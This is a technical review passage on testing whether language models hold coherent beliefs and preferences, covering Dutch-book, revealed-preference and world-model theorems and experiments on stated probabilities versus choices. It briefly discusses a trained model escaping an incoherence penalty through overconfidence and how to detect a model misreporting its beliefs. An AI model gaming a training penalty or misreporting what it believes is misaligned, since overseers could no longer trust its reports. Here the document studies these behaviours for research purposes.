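Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed how to derive them from choices. He considered preferences among acts, where an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for example, has one consequence if it rains and another if it does not. If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, there is exactly one probability function $P$, and a utility function $u$ that is unique apart from its zero point and unit, such that for any acts $f$ and $g$

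$$f \succsim g \iff \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] \ge \mathbb{E}_P[u(g)].$$

The notation $f \succsim g$ means that the agent likes $f$ at least as much as $g$. From enough choices of this kind alone, we could infer both what the agent believes and what it wants. We could then tell whether the model that refused the bet was averse to risk or had a lower credence than it reported.

Savage's axioms require the agent to rank every pair of acts, including absurd ones that nobody could offer, so no test can observe all the choices the theorem assumes. The axioms also include a continuity condition, which requires that the world can be divided into events so improbable that changing the consequence in any one of them, however drastically, would not reverse a strict preference. Andrews points out that conditions like this have no content for a finite set of options. A model's answers to a thousand prompts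 therefore cannot violate or confirm them. Completeness, the requirement that the agent rank every pair, is also hard to test, because a prompt that demands a choice between A and B will usually get one whether or not the model has a preference.

### Three tests that need no correct answers

Andrews therefore turns to representation theorems about finite sets of data, and for each he proposes a penalty that grows with the violation.

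The simplest comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who proved that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Write $p_i$ for the probability the model states for event $i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. A bettor chooses a stake $b_i$ on each event, with a negative stake meaning a bet against it. The penalty is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee per dollar staked:

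$$L(p)=\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

For the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.5, the bettor sells it half of each bet, receives 55 cents, and pays out 50, so the penalty is 0.05. The penalty also measures how far the credences are from coherence, because the smallest adjustment that makes them coherent is to lower each by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45.

Andrews and Sarkar applied this to the stock forecasts as follows:

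1. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. Combining the ranges in every possible way gives 14 events, leaving out the impossible one and the certain one.
2. They asked the model for the probability of each event in a separate conversation.
3. A computer then solved for the bettor's best stakes.

The model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, which add up to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the combined range. The bettor buys a third of a one-dollar bet on each range and sells a third of a one-dollar bet on the combined range. The payouts cancel in every outcome, which leaves a profit of (0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3, or just over one cent per dollar staked.

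To use the result in training, a developer could multiply the penalty by a weight and subtract the product from the model's reward. Because the penalty is continuous, even small improvements would raise the reward. If the model lowered its probability for the combined range to 0.80, the profit from these three bets would fall by half.

Probabilities can be made coherent without becoming less accurate. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an earlier proof that replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones, by Euclidean distance, reduces their total squared error whatever happens. For example, changing the probabilities of rain and no rain from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45 reduces the error from 0.41 to 0.405 if it rains and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it stays dry.

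However, a model can reach a low penalty for incoherence without learning anything. Dragonevskiy trained small open models to resist Dutch books. The profit available from bets on a claim and its negation fell by two orders of magnitude, but in half the runs the model collapsed into giving uninformative answers. Adding a term for calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match how often things turn out true, fixed this in small models. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, had almost no incoherence but was still nearly certain on most questions, which suggests that it had partly escaped the penalty by becoming overconfident.

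Afriat's theorem, from 1967, does for preferences what de Finetti's does for probabilities, using purchases as the data. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on coffee and tea. When coffee costs $1 and tea $2, it buys two coffees and four teas. When the prices are swapped, it buys four coffees and two teas. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $8, so the first purchase reveals a preference for the basket with more tea, and the second reveals the opposite. No utility function on which more is better fits both purchases. Afriat proved that if the data contain no such contradiction, including through longer chains of purchases, then some utility function does fit. Andrews's penalty depends on how far we must shrink the budgets before the contradiction disappears. Here it disappears when we count only what the model could have bought with $8, or 80% of its budget, so the penalty is 0.2.

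Neither test checks whether a model combines its beliefs with its preferences, and one explanation of the refused bet is that the model failed to do this. Andrews tests for it using a theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. The model divides a budget between claims that each pay a dollar in one state of the world. Suppose it has $10, and a claim on rain costs $2 while a claim on sun costs $1. It buys four rain claims and two sun claims. It has paid double for rain claims even though it already receives more money if it rains, which makes sense for a risk-averse or risk-neutral agent only if rain is at least twice as likely as sun. In a second round both claims cost $1, and the model buys four rain claims and six sun claims. For such an agent, that makes sense only if sun is at least as likely as rain, so no credence fits both rounds.

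Echenique and Saito's condition covers every such conflict. It requires the product of the price ratios along any suitably balanced chain of comparisons to be at most 1, and here it is 2 × 1 = 2. Andrews measures the violation by ignoring small differences between payoffs. If a payoff counts as larger only when two thirds of it still exceeds the other, six no longer counts as more than four and the conflict disappears, so the penalty is one third.

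In August 2026 Andrews knew of no test of this kind on language models. The closest work, by Yamin and colleagues, also uses the probabilities that models state. Subjective expected utility may also be too strict a standard, because it forbids preferring known risks to unknown ones, a preference many people think is reasonable. Andrews notes that economists have developed finite tests for some weaker standards too.

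A high consistency score means little if the test makes contradictions easy to avoid. Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's purchases scored above 0.997 out of 1 on the index behind Andrews's second penalty, better than human subjects. But Andrews observes that the choices involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and that contradictions are harder to avoid when there are more of both. He also recommends keeping the model's role fixed within each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that a model playing two different forecasters should give consistent answers across the two roles.

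### Must a next-word predictor be incoherent?

Training can reduce incoherence, but Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that it cannot get rid of it. The argument needs four premises:

- A program picks the model's words using the token probabilities, either by always taking the most probable token or by sampling.
- The token probabilities respect meaning. For example, the probability of "yes" after "Is A true?" equals the probability of "no" after "Is A not true?".
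- The model spreads its token probabilities over several answers to questions about how likely something is or which option is better. No single hypothesis gets as much as half.
- The questions come in separate conversations.

Suppose that A and B cannot both happen, and that the model's token probabilities reflect three hypotheses about how likely they are.

| Hypothesis | Weight | A | B | A or B |
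|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each row is coherent. If the program always picks the most probable answer, the model outputs 30% for A and 40% for B, the figures from the first hypothesis. For "A or B" it outputs 30%, because the other two hypotheses both give that figure and are together more probable than the first. If it trades $100 bets at these prices, it pays $70 for bets on A and B and receives $30 for a bet on "A or B". The payouts cancel, so it loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses and say 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which is the sum of the first two.

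A model's preferences can form a cycle, as majority votes can. Goldstein gives a weight of 0.4 to the ranking ABC and 0.2 each to BCA, CAB and CBA. The model then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6. Because its answers are sampled, the model may also contradict itself when asked the same question twice.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. A model could work out the average internally and put nearly all its probability on writing "21%". Goldstein accepts this but thinks training works against it, because a good predictor of human text has to spread probability over the many things people might write. That is a fair description of pre-training, but reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well, and a model that gives the best answer every time will score at least as well as one that varies. Goldstein treats fine-tuning as irrelevant because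 a fine-tuned model still has token probabilities. But the argument depends on how spread out those probabilities are, and fine-tuning can change that.

Andrews and Sarkar's data allow a rough check of the premise. They put each question to GPT-OSS-120B five times, and it gave the same answer all five times for 95% of them. If no answer had a probability above one half, all five runs would agree at most one time in 16, so the premise fails for most of these questions. The model's answers were still slightly incoherent with one another even though each was almost fixed, so Goldstein's mechanism is not the main cause here.

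Models that reason before answering can write out the steps that the person in Goldstein's example does in her head. They can list the hypotheses, average them and report the result, after which the final number is nearly certain. But Smolin and Wilder found that two lines of reasoning about the same case can end at different figures, so conclusions from separate conversations may not be consistent. Andrews and Sarkar found that the model's answers became less coherent when they told it to count how many past returns fell in each range and start from those proportions, but more coherent when they supplied the counts themselves.

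Goldstein agrees that the obstacle disappears within a single conversation, where the model's earlier answers are part of its input. Andrews and Sarkar likewise found that asking about all 14 events in one prompt reduced incoherence to about the level that rounding would produce. A program could also ask each question many times and average the answers, which in Goldstein's example would come to 21%, 25% and 46%. So a system built around a language model can be coherent even if the model's individual answers are not.

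Dragonevskiy attributes the problem to the training objective instead. Suppose the training text has two authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it, each with a recognisable style. The best possible predictor will give the claim a higher probability when the prompt resembles the first author's writing. If it gives 60% in one style and 40% in the other, a bettor can buy a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true for 40 cents, sell it for 60, and make 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data does not help, because style is evidence of who is writing. But a user asking about the world does not want the answer to depend on the style of the question. The argument gives good reason to expect incoherence after pre-training, but it does not prove that the incoherence survives fine-tuning, which has a different objective.

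Even if some incoherence is unavoidable, its size matters. Among the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The profit also measures how far a model's answers are from coherent ones, so corrections of about 0.2 percentage points would typically make GPT-OSS-120B's answers coherent. An error that small could not explain why a model that states a probability of 60% refuses a bet worth taking at any probability above 33%, though an error of 20 points might come close to explaining it.

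Any agent, including a person, also faces a practical limit on how coherent it can be. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no events have more than a billion possible combinations, and Dragonevskiy notes that checking for full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Goldstein thinks people differ from language models because human errors are noise or specific biases around a tendency to maximise expected utility, while token probabilities explain everything a language model does, including its errors. He objects on the same grounds to Hofweber and colleagues' proposal to read credences directly from token probabilities. Even if those probabilities are coherent, he argues, they do not combine with desires to produce actions as beliefs do. But a complete explanation of someone's behaviour in terms of neurons would not show that the person had no beliefs. It is more useful to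 compare what each kind of explanation lets us predict, and attributing a belief to a model may let us predict its next choice without computing any token probabilities.

Small errors could still be expensive for an agent that trades with an adversary. If the agent keeps accepting the bets, an adversary who makes 0.2 cents per dollar can build up a total profit without limit. Goldstein suggests that people might use money pumps to take resources from a dangerous AI system. This would probably not work for long against a system that keeps a record of its trades.

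### Recovering a world model from choices

The theorems so far concern whether an agent is consistent with itself, not whether it is right about the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent good enough at a wide range of goals must have learned how its environment works, and that an outsider can extract this knowledge just by watching which goals it pursues.

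Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the rules never change. The agent can see which state it is in, receives a goal, and acts deterministically. Goals are sequences of up to $n$ steps, such as reaching one place and then another, and a goal may offer alternatives. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance any agent could have. They don't assume that the agent has coherent preferences, or anything about how it works inside.

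Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button opens a door. We offer a robot a choice between two goals. It can turn left and then press the button 20 times, succeeding if the door opens at most $k$ times, or turn right and then press it 20 times, succeeding if the door opens more than $k$ times. The robot cannot change the probability that a press opens the door, so its best first move depends only on which result is more likely. We repeat the offer for each value of $k$. If the true probability is 0.35, the chance of at most six openings is 42% and the chance of at most seven is 60%. A perfect agent therefore turns right for every $k$ up to six and left from seven onwards, and from this switch we can conclude that the probability is about 0.30 to 0.35. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model of the environment.

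If $P$ is the true probability of some transition and $\hat P$ is the estimate, the error satisfies

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.07. For an agent that manages only a tenth of the best possible success rate ($\delta = 0.9$), the bound is 0.22, but it falls to 0.02 if the agent can keep this up for goals of 10,001 steps. So an agent can fail often and still have to know its environment well, provided its goals are long enough. However, it might not know that a rare transition is possible. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, the bound for $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$ is about 0.015, which is more than the probability.

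The result fails for short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal has to be met immediately after the first action, even a perfect agent's choices put no useful limits on any transition probability. Its choice shows that one action is at least as likely to work as another, but not how likely either is. With long goals, varying $k$ moves the point at which the agent should switch, just as varying the odds does in a betting experiment.

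Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the assumption about $\delta$. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank at about the rate given by the bound as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem covers only deterministic agents that see their whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. Otherwise, an agent could choose between the two goals by tossing a coin every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. Surprisingly, the extension also covers agents that see only part of their environment, even one for which every state looks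 the same. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without realising it, but must already know the odds to choose well. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it would not need to know the odds. The proof also lets the agent wander at random until it reaches the right state, so the proof might fail if time mattered.

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct an accurate model of the environment, but it does not follow that the agent contains a separate representation of that model or uses one to plan. A huge table listing the right first move for every goal would also satisfy the theorem. That might be enough for an interpretationist to say that the agent has a model of the environment, but not for a representationalist.

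Savage's theorem requires strict rationality but no competence, and it gives us the agent's own probabilities, which may be wildly wrong. Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts completely at random, which would not show that the agent had learned anything. Their theorem, by contrast, requires competence and gives us the true probabilities.

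### Why past behaviour does not settle future behaviour

Knowing what an agent has learned in one environment does not always tell us what it will do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider what they call a grounded agent, one that maximises expected utility and has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the environment where we observed it.

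In Bellot and colleagues' example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects the disease, and in 40% of patients it is at a certain level. Among these patients, the first treatment always works and the second works half the time. Now the AI must treat patients who take another drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to that level. The first treatment may not be the better choice now, because the other 60% of patients may differ in unmeasured ways, and there are no data on how they respond to either treatment once the drug has changed their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit all the data. In one, the first treatment would now work for 80% of patients and the second for 20%, while in the other, the first would work for 40% and the second for 80%. The AI's past decisions fit both models, so we cannot tell which treatment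 it will choose.

They also prove exactly when we can rule a decision out. Broadly, we can do so when the new situation resembles what was common in the old one. In the medical case, we add the proportion of all patients who had the relevant blood pressure and recovered under the first treatment to the proportion who had it and did not recover under the second. If the total is above 1, the AI will not choose the second treatment. Here the total is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so we can't rule it out. If 90% of patients had had that blood pressure, with the same success rates, the total would have been 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35, and we could have ruled it out.

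If the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, then its past behaviour rules out no decision. Even without a change, behaviour cannot reveal some of an agent's beliefs, such as whether it thinks its decisions are fair. By one definition, a decision is fair if the patient would have had the same outcome if they had belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with the agent thinking its decisions perfectly fair in this sense, and that no behaviour can show that it thinks them even close to fair.

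This is consistent with the world-model theorem, which varies the goals but keeps the environment fixed. Richens and colleagues explain that an agent can pursue every goal in one environment without knowing which of two linked variables causes the other, but it may need to know this when someone intervenes on one of them.

### Which assumptions language models meet

De Finetti's theorem has assumptions that are easy to meet, since it applies to any model that will state probabilities. It is less certain that a stated probability can be treated as a price. A model that writes "60%" may not be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1, in which case a Dutch book against its answers only measures their inconsistency. The tests on purchases and claims look at choices, but the model never receives the coffee or the money. A model that passes may have learned how a consistent shopper behaves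 without having such preferences itself. The tests also show only that some utility function fits the choices, so researchers have to estimate which one separately.

The world-model theorem fits board games and simulated maps fairly well because they have a finite number of states and fixed rules, although some moves cannot be undone. It fits an agent working on a company's computers much less well, because the agent sees only a few of the files, other people change them while it works, and deletions may be irreversible. Cifuentes's extension covers randomness and, with the caveats about goals and time, limited observation, but not changing rules or irreversible actions.

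The competence that the theorem requires is also hard to establish. Language models now complete long tasks, but ordinary evaluations do not test the particular family of goals the theorem concerns, such as making a door open at most seven times in 20 attempts. Success at writing software shows that a model knows a good deal about software, but not that the error bound holds for every action the model could take.

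To predict a model's behaviour in a new setting, we would also need to know that it is grounded and what goal it pursues. Grounding is plausible for an agent that has practised in an environment through reinforcement learning, and less so for one that has only read about it. The goal is harder to know, because developers know which behaviour they rewarded but not which goal the model learned as a result. In the medical example, suppose the AI pursues its own measure of health, which shows a recovery in at least 90% of the cases where the doctors' measure does. By the AI's estimate, the first treatment could then be worse than the second by up to 0.64, rather than 0.4, where the largest possible difference is 1. If we know nothing about how the two measures are related, this limit rises to 1, and the AI's past behaviour gives no evidence about which treatment it will choose.

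## Experiments comparing what models say is likely with what they choose

An experimenter cannot mark a language model's choice right or wrong without knowing the model's goal, and nobody can be sure what that goal is. Yamin and colleagues therefore assume no particular goal. They collect a model's probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, then check whether any possible goal could lead an agent with those probabilities to make those decisions.

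### Could a nearly rational agent hold the stated probability?

The agent in this test chooses by expected utility, except that random influences unrelated to the case sometimes change its choice. It may also distort probabilities, as people often do, as long as it never gives a larger probability less weight than a smaller one. For example, it may treat a 10% chance as if it were 20%. Even under these loose assumptions, the agent must meet two conditions, sufficiency and monotonicity.

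Sufficiency means that the agent's belief contains all the information about the outcome that affects its choice. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them turn out to have it. In separate conversations, the model diagnoses heart disease in 24 of those 30 patients (80%) but in only 14 of the 70 healthy ones (20%). If its estimate had been 30% for everyone, it could not have distinguished the sick patients from the healthy ones, and the two rates would have been about the same. Something in the records, perhaps a detail of the electrocardiogram, must have affected the diagnoses without affecting the stated probability.

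Another possible explanation is that the model is more willing to diagnose older patients for reasons unrelated to risk, and older patients are more often ill. Yamin and colleagues therefore repeat the test while controlling for the evidence in the record.

Monotonicity means that an agent's tendency to accept a bet changes in only one direction as its credence rises. The difference in expected utility between accepting and refusing is a linear function of credence, so it can rise or fall as credence rises, but not both. If a model accepts a bet 20% of the time when it states a probability of 30%, 70% of the time when it states 50%, and 40% of the time when it states 80%, no utility function can produce the peak at 50%.

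The paper's later version, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, uses a form of this condition called cyclic monotonicity, which also covers choices among more than two options. Let $q_k(a)$ be the probability that the agent chooses option $a$ when its credence is $p_k$, and let $U_k(a)$ be the expected utility of $a$ at that credence. For any list of credences $p_1,\dots,p_m$, with $q_{m+1}$ standing for $q_1$,

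$$\sum_{k}\sum_a q_k(a)\,U_k(a)\ \ge\ \sum_{k}\sum_a q_{k+1}(a)\,U_k(a).$$

In other words, the agent could not do better by choosing at each credence as it now does at the next one on the list. Suppose the bet in the example wins two points or loses one. Accepting is then worth 1.4 points on average at a credence of 80% and 0.5 points at 50%. The model accepts 40% of the time at the first credence and 70% at the second, so its expected total over the two cases is 0.4 × 1.4 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.91 points. Swapping the rates would raise the total to 1.18, so the condition fails. An agent that wanted to lose points would fail the same check between credences of 30% and 50%.

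Passing both tests proves little by itself, because a system that stated random numbers and chose at random would also pass. Yamin and colleagues therefore say that they can rule out that a stated probability is a rational agent's belief, but can never confirm it.

The paper's first version, *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (February 2026), covers four diagnosis problems: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. For the two childhood problems, a paediatrics expert had built a probabilistic model of symptoms and causes. The language models were GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

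Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and problem, by widely varying amounts. Yamin and colleagues measured how much knowing the true diagnosis, in addition to the stated probability, improved their predictions of a model's decision. For GPT-5 on heart disease, knowing the diagnosis reduced the prediction error by 16% with minimal reasoning and by 4% with high reasoning. More reasoning also made this reduction smaller in the other three problems, though for crying children it fell only from 15% to 12%. The reduction was 23% for DeepSeek R1 on fever and below 1% in several other combinations. Controlling for the record usually made the effect smaller, but it remained statistically significant in 12 of the 16 combinations.

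The models did better on monotonicity, and GPT-5 with high reasoning had no significant violations. Most of the other models' violations involved deferring. This may be because the experimenters asked whether the model felt able to decide before asking for a diagnosis, which made deferring a judgement about the model's own ability as well as about the patient.

Another test checked whether each model's probabilities were consistent with each other. If a model gives a 40% chance that a patient is over 50, a 30% chance of disease if so and a 10% chance if not, its overall probability of disease should be 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 18%. The language models' overall probabilities were usually further from the values implied by their other answers than a simple statistical model's were. The language models that acted most consistently on their stated probabilities did no better on this test. A model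 can therefore act fairly reliably on probabilities that are inconsistent with each other.

Wilder concludes that strong models come close enough to these conditions that describing them as having beliefs is useful, at least in simple tasks. GPT-5's results fit this conclusion better on diabetes, where the truth added almost nothing, than on crying children.

### Sixteen answers and one latent belief

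Noise alone can make a stated probability fail the sufficiency test. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a question, GPT-5's answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, even with high reasoning effort. If a model usually estimates 40% but answers 30% in one conversation, decisions based on its usual estimate will contain information that the 30% lacks. Smolin and Wilder therefore treat each answer as an imperfect measurement of a latent belief.

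The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model reads a person's profile from a US national health survey and judges whether that person has chronic kidney disease. In the social cases, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are, and judges whether a particular player is one. In the scientific cases, it reads descriptions of two versions of a survey experiment and judges which produced the higher average response.

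For every case, nine models each answered 16 prompts. Three of these asked how likely the event was: as a number, on a five-point verbal scale, and as a choice among ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 put four decision problems in three different ways:

| $r$ | "Act if the chance is at least…" | "This bet gains or loses…" | "Missing a real case costs…" |
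|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | +2 or −1 points | 2 times a false alarm |
| 4 | 20% | +4 or −1 points | 4 times a false alarm |
| 9 | 10% | +9 or −1 points | 9 times a false alarm |
| 19 | 5% | +19 or −1 points | 19 times a false alarm |

An agent that only counts points or costs should make the same decision for every prompt within a given row. With a credence of $z$, the bet is worth $rz-(1-z)$ points on average, which is positive when $z$ is above $1/(r+1)$. For $r=2$, this threshold is one third. The costs give the same threshold, because acting is better when the expected cost of a missed case, $rz$, exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm, $1-z$. Any systematic difference within a row is therefore due to the wording or, in the betting version, could also be due to risk aversion.

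The statistical model gives each case $i$ a single latent belief $z_i$ between 0 and 1. The probability that the language model says yes to decision $j$ is

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_{ij}=1\mid z_i)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z_i),\qquad \beta_j>0,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. The numbers $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are the same for every case. Together they fix the threshold, the belief at which the model says yes half the time, and $\beta_j$ determines how sharply its choices change there. Take a threshold of one third. With $\beta_j=1$, a model whose belief is 60% accepts 75% of the time, and one whose belief is 25% still accepts 40% of the time. With $\beta_j=4$ the figures are 99% and 16%. Since $\beta_j$ has to be positive, a stronger belief can never make a yes less likely.

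Smolin and Wilder estimated these parameters on some of the cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they inferred $z_i$ from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred it from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance index of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. They explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Giving each case two latent numbers instead of one, or allowing more flexible curves, did not improve the predictions.

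A sceptic might reply that the latent number need not be a belief. The word "hypertension" in a patient's profile could push every answer about kidney disease towards yes without any common estimate. The tests of transfer make this less plausible. Here Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate parameters for each decision with

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_{ij}=1\mid z_i)=\alpha+\beta\left[\operatorname{logit}(z_i)-\operatorname{logit}(\tau_j)\right],$$

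where $\tau_j$ is the threshold that the prompt implies. They could then estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from, say, the bets and the costs in two domains, and predict decisions with stated thresholds in the third. For the best models, these predictions ranked cases almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Associations with particular words in medical profiles would not help anyone predict votes in Werewolf. For weaker models, accuracy fell considerably when the wording or domain was new.

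For the best models, the stated probability alone predicted choices almost as well as all 16 answers, capturing over 90% of the full set's improvement over guessing. Suppose the full set gives a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gives 0.87. Guessing gives 0.50, so the stated probability captures 0.37 of the 0.40 improvement, or about 93%. For weak models, it captured considerably less.

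Violations of sufficiency also appear smaller when Smolin and Wilder use the latent belief instead of a single report. Among capable models, the average violation was below 5% on their scale. Yamin and colleagues used a different scale and older models, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much of the earlier failure was noise.

#### The refused bet

The row for $r=2$ contains the bet from the opening example, which a model refused after stating a probability of 60%. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent stated threshold, so their refusals at 60% may come from the wording. Their choices still tracked the latent belief, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but do not reliably convert them into the numbers a prompt asks for. These framing effects had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest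 of the three models they examined in detail.

The analysis is less able to detect misreported beliefs. It assumes that a model's stated probability equals its latent belief on average, because otherwise the scale of the latent number would be arbitrary. A model that always said 60% while acting on 25% would therefore appear to have unusually high thresholds. If the thresholds were high only for bets, the more likely cause would be risk aversion or the word "bet". If they were high for all three wordings, the model might be misreporting its belief or following instructions badly, and the data would not be enough to tell which.

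None of the thresholds exceeds 33.3%, so the study does not show whether models can hold back until they are nearly certain. The prompts also asked for reasoning before the answer, so a capable model could write down an estimate, compare it with the threshold and choose accordingly. That is a valid way to be consistent, but the consistency may not carry over to decisions a model makes without first reasoning about probabilities.

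#### How reasoning changes the estimate

Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's estimate depends on its reasoning by having Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each domain. They then asked for a probability five times from the end of each line. About half of the variation within a case came from the reasoning. This share doesn't measure how much the answers varied. If they all fell between 58% and 62%, the source of the variation would hardly matter.

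They also checked whether the differences affected decisions. This time they sampled 20 lines of reasoning for each case and asked all 16 questions after each one. Answers that followed one line of reasoning still helped to predict decisions that followed another, so instances of the same model share much of their belief about a case. Predictions were generally better when the answers and decisions followed the same reasoning, sometimes by a lot. We can therefore usefully attribute beliefs both to the model and to its instances, just as we might attribute both shared and individual beliefs to colleagues who have the same training but have thought about a case separately. Neither model in this experiment was among the strongest in the study, and the strongest models' reasoning might vary less.

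### Bets, searches and abstentions that contradict stated confidence

Other experiments found much less agreement between what models say and what they do. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first offered the models bets on a fair coin at deliberately wrong odds. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount, so they could do the arithmetic.

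The researchers then tested the models on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether one of three AI companies would have at least $100 billion in revenue in 2027. They asked each model for a probability and separately offered it a bet at the market's odds. Each model bet on the side its own probability favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their own forecasts more than half the time.

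However, only the betting prompt gave the market's probability, which was 45.4% in the revenue example. That probability is evidence, so a model that had said 70% might sensibly lower its estimate to 55% and bet less. It should still bet on yes, because a market probability of 45.4% is no reason to lower its estimate below 45.4%. Seeing the market's probability can therefore explain, by itself, bets that are too small, but not bets on the wrong side.

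Small changes in the estimate explain some of those mismatches. If a model's estimate is 50% in one conversation and 42% in another, its bet switches sides even though its view has hardly changed. Smolin and Wilder's equation allows for such reversals near a threshold, while a simple count of mismatches treats them the same as estimating 95% and betting on no. But random variation can't explain all the mismatches, because the models chose the same side about 90% of the time when Pal and colleagues changed the utility function in the prompt. Something in the betting prompt seems to have moved the estimates, possibly the worked example in the prompt they print, which shows a bet on yes and none on no.

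Pal and colleagues also gave the models trivia questions and a search tool, which the researchers described as reliable. A consistent model should search more often when it is less confident. Most did, but the relationship was only moderate, and for Mistral Small it was close to zero when the researchers used its stated confidence. In a third experiment, they told the models that their answers were wrong and recorded which answers the models gave up. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means a model is always more likely to defend a confident answer than a doubtful one, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. Asking the open models to state their confidence as a percentage with their first answer raised their average score by 0.19 when the researchers measured confidence by sampling many answers. As with GPT-5's diagnoses, a little explicit thought about uncertainty seems to help.

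In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine, and abstaining scores zero. Answering is then worthwhile only when the model is at least 90% confident. The models' stated confidence was informative, yet they mostly kept answering when the penalties were high. A simple rule that used their stated confidence to decide when to abstain would have avoided large losses, so the problem was in how the models acted on their confidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that training and leaderboards may be responsible. A model could learn to guess if wrong answers were scored no lower than blank ones.

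### Do the probabilities obey the rules, and do they respond properly to evidence?

The betting experiments take the models' stated probabilities as given. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) tested whether such probabilities are coherent. For any two events, the probabilities of A and of B should add up to the same total as the probabilities of "A and B" and of "A or B". The models broke rules like this systematically, in ways that resembled human errors. When they were asked about the same event repeatedly, their answers also varied most for events of moderate probability, as people's answers do.

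Andrews and Sarkar found that adding irrelevant details to a question about stock returns could increase incoherence tenfold. So a low incoherence score on a clean prompt, such as their best model's loss of a fraction of a cent per dollar, may not hold in a real conversation full of irrelevant details.

A model can also be coherent at each moment and still change its mind badly. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models' new probabilities were from those that Bayes' theorem gives when applied to their own earlier ones. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disease at 20%. It also says that a test comes back positive for 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it. After a positive result it should say

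$$\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{0.2\times 0.8+0.8\times 0.2}=50\%.$$

If the model gives 35%, its probabilities are inconsistent. Some of the methods Chen and colleagues used to get a model to take in evidence produced updates close to those Bayes' theorem prescribes, while with others the model seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb.

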